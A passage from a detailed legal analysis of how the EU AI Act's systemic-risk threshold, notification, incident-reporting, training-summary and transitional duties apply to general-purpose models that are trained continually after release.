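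The company can also write the first report to cover the updates it expects to make. The report must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold. The safety margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The company could therefore account for the training planned through December in its assessment, and state that the conclusions hold up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and up to certain scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Updates within those limits would not normally require a new report.

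Nobody can reliably predict what capabilities a given amount of training will produce, so the limits should depend mainly on test results, with compute as a backstop.

Many small updates can add up to a large change. The provision on similarly safe models partly guards against this, because only a version that has been through the full assessment can serve as the reference. If the September version is the reference, the company compares the October, November and December versions with it, rather than each with its predecessor.

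The Code also requires a new report at least every six months for the signatory's most capable models. A report delivered on 29 September 2026 would need an update by 29 March 2027. The Code makes an exception if the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month. A company might try to use this exception indefinitely by releasing a slightly better version every 30 days, but this should fail because the Commission's lifecycle rule treats each release as another version of the same model.

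### Incidents around the crossing

The company can start reporting serious incidents immediately if it has kept the right records. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory has two days to send an initial report if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days for a death, and fifteen for a breach of fundamental-rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

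Suppose the model contributes to a death on 20 September, and the company learns of this on 28 September. The company had no duty under Article 55 to report incidents when the death occurred, but it has one by the time it finds out. Neither the Act nor the Code specifically addresses an incident that happens before a model crosses the threshold and is discovered afterwards. The safer course is to report it by 8 October, which may be before the company has notified the Commission of the crossing.

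The initial report covers the chain of events and the model's involvement, and a later one must analyse the root cause. Samwald and colleagues warn that a company may have lost or overwritten the necessary information by the time it learns of an incident. The risk is higher when a company replaces its weights every few hours. Unless it archives old versions and records which one answered each request, it may not be able to reproduce what the model did.

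### The public summary of training content

A provider must publish a summary of training content whether or not its model crosses the threshold, but continual training affects this summary more than any other document. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the provider to publish the summary when the model reaches the market and to cover every stage of training in it. The mandatory sections do not have to include information that the model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model "actively learns" from it.

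Paragraph 29 of the July 2025 text requires a provider to update the summary every six months if it trains a released model on additional data that changes what the summary should contain, or sooner if the new data makes a "materially significant" change necessary. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that the provider should publish the new summary in parallel with the modified model. If the six months run from the June release, the example company's first routine update was due on 1 December 2026. Crossing the threshold on 26 September does not by itself require an earlier update.

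Much of the template is too coarse to reflect steady updates. The largest size category for text is "more than 10 trillions tokens", and the example model had already trained on about 19 trillion at release, so adding 41 billion a day will never change its category. The provider gives the date of the newest data it collected and says whether the model continues to train on new or changing data after that date. A provider that keeps using the same kinds of source may therefore have little to revise.

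Other entries can change suddenly. The template has an entry for whether the provider trained the model on users' interactions with it. If the provider answered no in June and began training on users' conversations in August, the published answer became false. The Commission does not define "materially significant", but this change should qualify, because one purpose of the summary is to help people exercise their data-protection rights. Starting to scrape news sites on a large scale would probably qualify too, because rightsholders rely on the list of the most heavily scraped domains. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, and smaller ones the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

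A provider that releases a new version every month can use one summary for all of them if the summaries would be identical. Otherwise, each new version's summary only needs to cover the data added since the original model and link to the original summary. A rightsholder then has to read both summaries to find out what data went into the current version. A single summary with dated revisions would be easier to use, and the template already has a field for links to earlier versions.

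## Whether the new duties reach versions already released

On 29 September 2026 the company in the running example releases its first version above 10^25 FLOP. Many customers still use the June version because they tested their own products on it and an update might break those products. The June weights have not changed since release, but the model they belong to is now in the stricter class.

The Commission will almost certainly not apply the new duties to what the company did before the model crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether those duties cover the June version while customers still use it, and no official text addresses the question. The company has to add to its old records but rarely has to redo the work they describe.

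### What the company did before the crossing

EU courts presume that laws do not apply retroactively. In *Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002), the Court of Justice held that substantive rules apply to situations from before their entry into force only if this clearly follows from their terms, objectives or general scheme. The presumption protects legal certainty and legitimate expectations, since people plan around the law in force when they act.

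New rules apply immediately to the *future* effects of an existing situation. The Court took this principle from its judgment in *Licata* (1986). The claimant in the 2002 case was a Polish language assistant at a German university. She had signed a fixed-term contract in 1992, before an agreement between the European Communities and Poland banned discrimination against Polish workers in their conditions of employment. The Court applied the ban to her contract from the day the agreement took effect, because the contract had not yet expired.

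In *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015), the Court said that a new rule does not apply to situations that "have arisen and become definitive under the old law", but does apply to their future effects and to new situations. A law can depart from this through special provisions on its own timing, which is important for models released before August 2025.

Svenskt Tenn, a Swedish company, had registered a fabric pattern based on a map of Manhattan as an EU trade mark, and its opponents tried to cancel the registration on a ground that legislators had added later. Wolters Kluwer's *“Other characteristics” of the new Article 7(1)(e)(iii) EUTMR do not apply retroactively* reports that the Court refused. Registering a mark counts as definitive because it is a finished act. Releasing a model is arguably a finished act too, but serving it to customers every day is ongoing, more like the language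 assistant's job.

These cases fit the running example only by analogy, because Article 55 was already in force when the company released its model in June 2026. On 26 September a fact about the model changed, not the law. The same result follows from the Act without these cases, because the stricter duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission dates those duties from the moment a model meets the condition for systemic risk, and has not indicated that they apply earlier. The company therefore broke no rule by releasing the June version without the risk assessment that Article 55 requires, and the Commission could not fine it for that in October.

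Earlier conduct can still matter in other ways. The company may already have missed its notification deadline in July, and a later designation would not really be retroactive, because it would confirm duties that arose when the model crossed the threshold.

The company must also consider past facts when carrying out a present duty. The compute total consists of past training. If users found a way round the model's safeguards in July, an October risk assessment that left this out would be inadequate, even though the company had no duty to assess anything in July.

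### Two readings of the June version's status

On one reading, all versions of a model enter the stricter class when its total training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 classifies models, and the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. The June version would therefore enter the class along with the September one.

Article 51 does not mention versions, so it is sound to start by treating the model as a whole as being in the class. That the duties then cover every version is a reasonable inference. The European Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, including while it is available and in use. A provider could hardly claim to have assessed how people use its model if it had ignored the version most of them were using. The lifecycle rule is official, but it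 is the Commission's interpretation and a court could reject it.

This reading allows versions to be treated differently. The guidelines call for measures proportionate to the risk and allow a mix of ongoing checks and more thorough ones before key decisions. A weaker, older version might need only a light check.

The other reading gives each version its own total. The Commission's annex counts compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the training from June to September contributed nothing to the June weights. The June version therefore stays at 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP however long the company trains its successors. The later training also did not make the June version more capable, so if compute is a stand-in for capability, there is no obvious reason to reclassify it.

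Both points about the June weights are hard to dispute. However, the argument holds only if "model" in Article 51 means "version", and the Commission dropped the distinction between models and versions from its final guidelines. The glossary in the Code of Practice allows that reading, but the Code cannot change the Act.

A provider could not use the second reading to avoid the threshold, because the September version includes all the earlier training and so is in the class on either reading. Only the status of older versions is in doubt.

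The choice also affects which companies become providers by modifying the model, and the broader definition can exclude some of them. Suppose another company takes the June weights in October and trains them with a further 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original model is the June version alone, a third of its compute is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company meets the Commission's one-third criterion and becomes a provider. If the original model is the whole lineage, which has used just over 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.4 × 10^24, and the company stays below it. In both cases, the modified weights have had 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP of training.

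The difference is even larger for a modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original compute. The limit is then fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is in the stricter class, and a third of 10^23 if it is not. A company that fine-tunes the June weights with 10^23 FLOP would therefore be a provider only if the June version is outside the class. Putting the old version in the stricter class would relieve most modifiers of duties. That may be defensible if the original provider is now managing the risk, but nobody seems to have planned it.

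The Commission would probably adopt the whole-model reading if a provider asked, because it follows more naturally from the lifecycle rule. A court could adopt either reading. For a version that the company hosts itself, the two readings may require similar amounts of work, since the company can compare the June version with the September one it has just assessed. The older version is not necessarily safer, because later training may have taught the model to refuse dangerous requests that the June version still answers.

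### Changed products in the Blue Guide

EU product law has dealt with similar problems for decades. The European Commission's general manual on this law is *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), and the AI Act belongs to the family of laws it covers.

Under the Blue Guide's basic rule, a product must comply with the law in force when its maker places it on the market. Shops can keep selling that item after the rules change, unless the new rules provide otherwise. The rule applies to each item separately, so a manufacturer cannot keep making an old design under the old rules. If the June version is like an item already in the shops, its status does not change in September.

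An altered product can count as new. *The 2022 Blue Guide*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, lists three conditions. The change must affect the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also alter the nature of the hazard or increase the risk, and the altered product must be available on the market or in service.

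CMS's *2022 Blue Guide* explains that software updates are generally like maintenance, but some software changes modify a product so much that it needs a new assessment. Hogan Lovells' *New EU Blue Guide June 2022* adds that the maker may then need new technical documentation and a new declaration that the product complies with EU law.

The September version would probably not be a new product under this test, because it is barely more capable than the August one. Product law would treat the monthly versions as one well-maintained product, so no new duties would begin on 26 September. Article 51 gives a different result because it depends on a running total of training compute, which can pass the threshold without any noticeable change in risk.

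If the September update had been a major overhaul, the new version would have to meet the rules as a new product, but unmodified copies of the June version would keep their old status. The Blue Guide therefore supports the reading that gives each version its own training-compute total, at least for old versions.

The argument that product law exempts versions already released is not strong. Product law mostly regulates an item when it first reaches the market, whereas Article 55 requires a provider to keep assessing and protecting the model and reporting serious incidents. The idea of an individual item also fits a hosted model badly. If a customer sends a request in October to a version released in June, the company runs the model again and sends back an answer, not a copy of the model. This looks like new conduct under the current rules rather than the resale of an old product. A provider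 could still cite the EU's Blue Guide on product rules in court, since the AI Office proposed in April 2025 to interpret "placing on the market" in line with it.

### Versions in use, withdrawn or published

The table applies the two readings to the example. All the entries are inferences, because neither the Act nor the guidelines address these cases.

| Situation | Whole model in the class | Each version has its own total |
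|---|---|---|
| The company still serves the June version | All the Article 55 duties cover it | Only the ordinary duties cover it |
| The company withdrew the June version on 1 September | It must protect the stored weights | It has no new duties for this version |
| The company published the June weights for download | The duties apply, but the company can do only some of what they require | The ordinary duties and open-source exemptions continue |
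| The June version caused a serious incident in July, and the company learns of it in October | It should report the incident | It need not report, but should use the incident as evidence |

The readings differ most sharply on incident reporting for a version still in service. If the June version contributes to a death in mid-October, the company must report it only under the first reading. Reporting is a small burden compared with the risk of choosing the wrong reading, so a sensible company would report.

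The company could also move its remaining customers to the September version and close the June one, though the Act does not require companies to retire old versions. This would end the uncertainty, but customers would need time to retest their products, and the company would have no earlier version to fall back on if the new one went wrong. Most companies would be better off announcing an end date a few months away and doing a light assessment of the June version in the meantime.

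Withdrawing a version removes most of the risk from its use, but the company usually keeps the weights, and a thief who copied them would have a model with about 80% of the September version's training. Under the whole-model reading, the archived weights need the same kind of protection as the weights in service. The company also has to check that the version is out of use, because some customers may run it on their own servers, and closing the public service does not affect those copies.

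Published weights are the hardest case. Suppose the company put the June version online for anyone to download, then kept training the model privately. By late September, thousands of people may have copies of that version. If the whole model enters the class, the company loses its open-source exemptions and must assess and reduce risks from copies it cannot see or change.

Changing the licence would do little, because the open-source licence Apache 2.0 grants its rights irrevocably, so people who already have the weights can keep using them and passing them on. The company can still take down its own download page, publish warnings and safer settings, offer filtering tools, and follow public reports of misuse. It can no longer keep the June weights secret, so the cybersecurity duty can protect little besides the later versions.

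Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to recall a model, whether or not it is in the stricter class. The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, as a measure that aims to get a system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. Applied to weights, that definition would require the provider only to try to do one of these things. EU courts also accept that nobody has to do the impossible. The provider would therefore not break the law just because copies remained online, but it might if it did nothing while its own page still offered them.

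Under the whole-model reading, a company that publishes a model below the threshold and then continues training it takes on duties it can only partly perform for the published copies. It could avoid them by never publishing, or by starting its next model from scratch. The second reading avoids this unattractive result, and a case about published weights is probably the best one for a provider to bring if it wants a court to adopt that reading. Until a court does, a company that expects to cross the threshold should assess the last version it plans to publish before publishing it, while it can still hold the weights back.

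### Incidents from before the crossing

The company has no duty under Article 55 to report an incident that happened, and that it learned of, before 26 September. If the model contributed to a serious injury on 10 July and the company learned of it two days later, the time for reporting passed while the company had only the ordinary duties, so requiring a report now would apply the new duties retroactively.

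The answer is less clear if the company learns of the July incident in October. Article 55 requires a provider to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, and the company would get that information when it is already subject to the duty. The company might argue that the relevant event is the incident itself, which was over before the duty began. The argument for applying the duty is stronger, because the duty would cover only what the company does from October onwards. If each version has its own compute total, the company could still object that the June version was never in the class.

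Some incidents also have continuing effects. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including theft of the weights and a model copying its own weights to another computer. Suppose a thief copied the company's latest weights on 20 August, after about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and the company discovered this the same week. In August, the company had no duty under Article 55 to report the theft. On 26 September the thief still has the weights, and the company still has to find out where they are and decide what to do.

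Under the Court's formula, the new duty would not apply to the company's silence in August but could apply to the continuing effects. The company should therefore report the theft, along with any corrective measures, after the model crosses the threshold. The same reasoning applies to a July injury caused by a fault that the company has not yet fixed. These answers are all inferences. The guidelines concern only the AI Act, so the company may have to report the incident to another authority in any case.

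### Which old records need more work

Once the model crosses the threshold, the company must provide extra documentation that covers adaptations such as fine-tuning, so it has to describe the updates it made between June and September. It does not have to claim that it tested those updates to the Article 55 standard, or repeat every old test on weights that nobody uses.

Gaps in the old records are more serious than inadequate old tests. If the company no longer knows which data it used in the August update, it has probably broken the ordinary documentation duty, which has applied since the June release. Crossing the threshold does not excuse that breach. The provider of an open-source model was exempt from this duty until the model crossed the threshold. It now has to reconstruct what it can from code, logs and staff, and should record what it could not recover.

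Past compute is the only record the company may have to recalculate, because the count for systemic risk covers more compute than the count for ordinary documentation. If the original figure was too low, the company should correct it and keep the earlier calculation, which would help show why it had not noticed sooner that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Models released before 2 August 2025

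The law changed while older models were already on the market. Under Article 111(3) of the Act, providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027. This is a special timing provision of the kind the Court mentioned in *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage*, so it overrides the ordinary rule that new duties apply immediately to the future effects of an existing situation.

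The article does not address what happens if the provider keeps changing the model. Clifford Chance (2025) pointed out that the Act leaves unclear whether changes made from 2 August 2025 could make a provider lose the later deadline, and that this depends on what counts as a new model. According to the European Commission, the later deadline covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so a provider can update an old model without losing the extra time.

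Suppose a second company released a model on 1 July 2025 after 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training. It began updating the model on 1 June 2026 at the same rate as the company in the running example, so its total also passes 10^25 FLOP on 26 September 2026. The first company must notify the Commission by 12 October, but it is less clear whether the second must.

The text supports the second company. Article 111(3) covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" and makes no exception for notification. Whether it applies depends on when the provider released the model, not on whether the model already met the threshold in August 2025. The Commission's transitional rule also supports this reading, because under it the Commission asked for notices in August 2025 only about models that providers intended to release *after* that date. The extra time for updated models is therefore official, but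 the conclusion that a crossing in 2026 needs no notice until 2027 is a strong inference from it.

None of the arguments for immediate notice easily overcomes an article that names the models it covers and sets a deadline. One is that a crossing in September 2026 is a new event, and legislators may have meant the extra time for problems providers already had when the duties began. EU courts also tend to read exceptions narrowly, and Recital 97 provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Finally, the wording "take the necessary steps" suggests a provider should be making progress before the deadline.

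The second company would still be wise to contact the AI Office now. The European Commission has promised to help providers of older models prepare, and an informal message commits the company to very little. The company also should not leave the work until the last day, because it may be starting from nothing and will need a notice, a risk assessment, documentation, adequate security and a way of reporting incidents by 2 August 2027. It has until the same date to publish its summary of training content, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*.

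### Whether the later deadline rewards updating an old model

The two companies in the example have models with the same compute total, and customers may use them for the same things. The stricter duties apply to the first company from 26 September 2026, 310 days before they apply to the second. On that date, the second company does not yet have to meet even the ordinary duties, which have applied to the first since June. This gives a provider a reason to keep updating an old model instead of releasing a new one.

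The size of the update makes no difference under the lifecycle rule. The second company could add ten times the original compute and keep its deadline, as long as the work was not a new large pre-training run that started a new lifecycle. The guidelines are unclear about when a second run does that, so a provider planning such a large update would run a real risk of losing its deadline.

For most companies the advantage is probably modest. By December 2026 it has less than eight months left. Large developers have also released newer models that the duties already cover, so they need the staff, procedures and security anyway. An old architecture may be expensive to run or hard to improve. The incentive is strongest for a smaller company whose only important model dates from before August 2025 and that would otherwise have to set up a risk-assessment team immediately.

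High-risk AI systems, by contrast, lose their exemption once their design changes significantly, under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the exemption depends on the date of the first unit, and that later units of the same type and model share it. If the design-change rule applied to general-purpose models, the second company's small monthly updates might not end its extra time, but doubling the model's training compute surely would.

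The legislators rewrote the rule for high-risk systems in Article 111(2) and added a deadline for systems that generate synthetic content in Article 111(4). They left Article 111(3), which covers general-purpose models, unchanged a year after the Commission had published its lifecycle reading. A provider could argue that they accepted that reading, but the argument is only mildly helpful because they may not have considered it. There is also a good reason for the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models to differ. If changes to a system didn't end its exemption, most high-risk systems could stay exempt forever, while every older general-purpose model has to comply in August 2027 whether or not it changes.

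The AI Office's April 2025 draft would have narrowed the gap by treating a large enough update by the same provider as a distinct model. The draft did not say how this would affect the transition, but a distinct model first released in 2026 could hardly have been on the market before August 2025, so it would presumably not have qualified for the later deadline.

The draft's limit for the ordinary duties is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which the second company uses in roughly four hours. Its first monthly update would therefore have ended the extra time to meet the duties on documentation, copyright and the training summary. If successive updates counted together, it would have reached the systemic-risk limit of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP around 24 November 2026, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The stricter duties would then have started with the next release, about two months after the crossing instead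 of ten.

The draft would therefore have treated old and new models more fairly, but one company could have had different deadlines for different duties on the same set of weights. The final rule is much easier to apply, but it gives older models a temporary advantage, which the Commission seems to have accepted.

### Retraining and unlearning

A provider may have trained an older model on material it cannot identify, or on data it collected without checking whether rightsholders had opted out. Fixing this could mean retraining the model without the material, which is very expensive, or "unlearning" the material through further training meant to remove its influence, which often works poorly.

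The European Commission does not require retraining or unlearning for models released before 2 August 2025 if this is impossible for actions already taken, if some information about the training data is missing, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. To comply, the provider must instead disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its summary of training content.

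A change in the wording matters for continual training. The AI Office's April draft limited the relief to models "already trained before 2 August 2025" and tied it to copyright measures. The final text covers models already on the market by that date and refers to "actions performed in the past", but doesn't specify the date before which an action counts as past.

Suppose the second company scraped news sites in July 2026, ignored their opt-outs, and trained its next update on the articles. The relief in the final text is better read as limited to work done before the duties began in August 2025, which would exclude this scraping. A more generous reading might excuse it in August 2027 because it would by then be in the past, but that would let a provider create the problem during the period it had been given to prepare, which cannot be the purpose. A provider collecting data in 2026 knows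 what records it will need, so it would struggle to call recovering them later a disproportionate burden. EU copyright law also applies in the meantime, whatever the AI Act's deadlines.

The relief does not seem to cover safety. If the second company finds in 2027 that its model gives useful help with biological weapons, it must reduce that risk, and further training may be the only adequate way. The company in the running example cannot use the relief for its June 2026 model, even for data it collected years earlier, because it released the model after the cut-off.

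## Arguing that a model past the threshold does not pose systemic risk

A provider whose model has passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute can still ask the Commission to keep it out of the systemic-risk class. The threshold creates only a presumption, so Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets the provider submit arguments against the classification with its notification. If the company in the running example succeeds, the duties that began on 26 September 2026 end. A provider of an open-source model would presumably also regain its exemptions.

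The Act gives little detail on how to contest a classification, and the AI Office's April 2025 draft guidelines did not cover it. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the procedure for doing so as one of the key contributions of the final guidelines.

### What the provider has to prove

Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, the provider must demonstrate that "exceptionally" its model poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. Under paragraph 37 of the guidelines, the provider's evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so the arguments fail if the Commission is left unsure.

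The provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but still poses no systemic risk. The second argument is very hard to make. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and partly by foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The provider would have to show that a model as capable as the best in the world has neither the reach nor the potential for harm.

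The provider also cannot rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission rules out arguments about existing or planned mitigations in paragraph 40. A model with a good filter against requests about weapons still poses the risk. The filter can help the provider meet its duty under Article 55 to reduce risk, but it does not remove that duty. A provider that kept the dangerous material out of the training data is in a somewhat better position, because the model may lack the capability itself. But a gap in one subject does not show that the model is behind other models overall.

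Most providers would therefore argue that their model lacks high-impact capabilities. This fits awkwardly with Article 52(2), which is about models that *do* have them. The Commission accepts the argument anyway, which seems right, since otherwise a provider could never rebut the presumption.

The Commission expects providers to submit benchmark results, either actual or forecast from scaling analyses, which predict a model's performance from smaller or earlier training runs. It also strongly advises them to describe the model's architecture and size, its data and training methods, its inputs and outputs, the tools it will use and how much text it can process at once.

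A provider that crosses the threshold after release has better evidence about its model than one that gives notice before pre-training, which can only forecast what its model will do. When its notice is due on 15 July, the example company has a working model, trained with about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, that customers have used for six weeks. It needs to forecast only the effect of further training, up to the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP it expects to reach by the end of December.

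### While the Commission decides

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. The stricter duties apply until the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments. If the Commission did so on 1 December, the example company would have been under those duties for 66 days for a model that, according to the Commission, did not belong in the class. The company could argue in court that it never had those duties, but it would be unwise to count on winning.

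This is a good reason to notify early. A notice on 15 July gives the Commission 73 days to consider the arguments before the model crosses the threshold. If it accepts them in that time, the model presumably never enters the class.

The provider should also submit its arguments when it notifies the Commission. The Act allows them "with its notification", and the formal right to request reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. A provider that notifies without arguments may have no formal way to contest the classification later, even if its model falls far behind the most advanced models.

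### The distance to the leading models

The European Commission judges whether a model has high-impact capabilities by comparing it with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model is just over 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023.

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 38 times what the example company expects to have used by December 2026. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest models had kept to that trend after Grok-3, they would have reached 4 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, or 400 to 600 times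 the threshold, though this extrapolation could be well off. Even with no growth since Grok-3, a model at the threshold in September 2026 would have about a fiftieth of the compute of a model that was 19 months old.

The company can also point to the number of models trained with more compute. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. On compute alone, the example model would not be close to either group.

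One weakness of this argument is that it applies to every model just above the threshold, while the Act requires an exceptional case based on the model's specific characteristics. The Commission could reply that if the threshold is outdated, the threshold should be changed. Its own guidelines make that reply difficult because they treat how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP as relevant. Still, a provider should lead with its model's test results and use compute as supporting evidence. If the Commission accepted such arguments from tens of providers, it would in effect raise the threshold without publishing a new rule.

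### Capable models with modest compute

A model can also be more capable than its training compute suggests. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute, and Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as recent examples. A model can also improve its answers by reasoning at length before responding, and this "test-time" compute doesn't count toward the training total.

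General efficiency gains weaken a rebuttal less than they may seem to. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is probably much better than one trained with the same amount in 2023, but the leading developers also have better methods, and they apply them to far more compute. The gap between a smaller provider's model and theirs closes only if the smaller provider knows something the leaders don't, or if extra compute no longer helps the leaders much.

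Distillation is a more serious problem for the provider. A provider does not have to count the compute used to train a teacher model, so it can transfer much of a very large model's ability into a small one and report a modest total. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is probably close to the threshold, learned from several expert models. If V4-Pro crossed the threshold, its compute would be weak evidence of whether it matched the leading models, and the Commission would have to look at its scores.

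The definition of high-impact capabilities also leaves open how many capabilities must match those of the most advanced models. A model could be far behind in general knowledge but as good as any other at finding software vulnerabilities. A single capability like this can be enough for serious harm, even if the model's average score would support a rebuttal. Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average performance across many tasks much better than performance on any one task. The provider should therefore report results for the dangerous capabilities separately, and the Commission should be reluctant to accept an average.

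A relative test can exclude models that are still dangerous. If the leading models keep improving, a model that could have given real help to an attacker in 2025 may no longer count as one of the most advanced in 2027, although it can do everything it could before. Erben and colleagues suggest this might be tolerable because society adapts and stronger models may help defend against weaker ones. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI to find and fix the flaws attackers would exploit, but less so for biological weapons. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII after accepting a provider's arguments.

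### When an accepted model keeps training

The European Commission's acceptance depends on facts about the model, and further training changes them. Under paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the provider must notify the Commission again if any of those facts changes substantially, if it learns that one will, or if it learns that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then replace its acceptance with a rejection, and the model "becomes" a model with systemic risk. That wording suggests the duties start from the new decision, though the Commission might take a harsher view if the original information was misleading.

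The guidelines do not define a substantial change. If a provider releases a version every few hours, the compute total changes with every release, and some of the scores probably do too. To catch gradual change, the provider has to compare each version with the one the Commission assessed.

A compute trigger would be the easiest to apply. The Commission could reuse its one-third criterion for downstream modifiers. If it accepted the example model on the basis of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would take about 234 days to add a third of that, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But capability can change much faster. In the fine-tuning case from Erben and colleagues, about 2% more compute was enough for a large gain in mathematics, and the example model would reach a 2% increase after two weeks of training.

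A trigger based on test scores addresses this more directly. Suppose the company's model averages 45 points on an agreed set of tests when the Commission accepts its arguments, and the leading models average 80. The decision could require the company to submit a new notice when its model reaches 60. If the model gained 1.5 points a month, it would get there in ten months. By then the leading models might average 95, so the gap would still be 35 points and the Commission could quickly accept the arguments again.

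The Commission could avoid that extra notice by tying the trigger to the gap between the model and the leading models, for example when it falls to half its original size. That trigger would be harder to plan for, because the gap depends on what competitors release, and it would let the model improve without limit as long as the leaders improved too. The gap also shrinks artificially when the best models approach full marks and the test can no longer separate them. A fixed score seems better, even if it produces some unnecessary notices.

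Some changes should require a notice before anyone has run the tests. These include giving the model new tools, distilling a much stronger model into it, and starting a large new round of reinforcement learning. The Commission asks about tools and training methods in the original submission, so it may have relied on the answers.

The most workable arrangement is probably to require a new notice when the model reaches a fixed score on any important capability, undergoes any of a short list of changes, or passes a compute limit, which is there in case the tests miss something. This needs no new law, because the duty to notify again comes from the acceptance decision. The Commission can write the triggers into that decision, and a provider can propose them in its submission. The provider should propose scores that leave the model some room to improve, since an argument that depends on the model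 staying exactly as it is will soon fail under continual training.

A provider whose rebuttal is accepted should also keep some capacity for risk assessment, because its model could return to the stricter class within months and the guidelines provide no grace period for that case either.

### Proposals to move the threshold

A higher threshold would make most of these arguments unnecessary. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but the Commission has some discretion over when a change has become necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

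Pressure to change the threshold goes back to at least summer 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September 2025, but by April 2026 it had not committed to an update. It appears not to have adopted a delegated act or opened a public consultation on a new figure by early December 2026. If the Commission adopted a delegated act now, the Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object, so it would take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

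Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the present threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator can examine only a limited number properly. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for the regulator to plan around. They also want reviews twice a year, because the training compute of leading models grows four- to five-fold a year and so doubles about every six months.

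Their figure already looks low by their own reasoning. If the threshold had followed that growth since legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, it would now be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. They also discuss setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would give 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP based on Grok-3 and perhaps ten times that based on the extrapolation to September 2026. Such a threshold would adjust automatically, but providers would find it hard to plan around, and a leading developer could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

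The main argument against raising the threshold is that, as training becomes more efficient, the same amount of compute produces more dangerous models. A regulator that wanted to cover every model above a certain level of capability would have to keep lowering the threshold. Erben and colleagues accept this but would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models that are not especially capable. They would deal with the spread of capabilities to smaller models by other means. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold.

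Continual training makes that choice riskier. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers mostly kept their existing base models and improved them with post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but a provider that updates a released model every few hours is doing something close to it. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would no longer receive a notice with the provider's own test results, so it would have to find out by other means if the example model became dangerous.

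### What a new threshold would mean for models already in the class

Article 51 has no rule for models that are already in the class when the threshold changes. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the effect on such a model would probably depend on how it entered the class.

| Why the model is in the class | Likely effect of a rise to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Its compute is between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the provider sent no arguments | The presumption ends and the model leaves the class |
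| Its compute is in the same range, and the Commission rejected the provider's arguments | The rejection may stand until the Commission withdraws it |
| The Commission designated it under Annex XIII | None, but the provider can request reassessment six months after the designation |
| It demonstrably matches the most advanced models | None |

If a new threshold removes the presumption of systemic risk, the effect on a provider whose arguments the Commission rejected depends on the reasons for the rejection. If the Commission found only that the evidence was too thin to overcome the presumption, its decision no longer has a basis. If it found that the model matches the leading models, the new threshold does not affect the decision. In either case, the provider should ask the Commission for a written answer before it stops its risk assessments.

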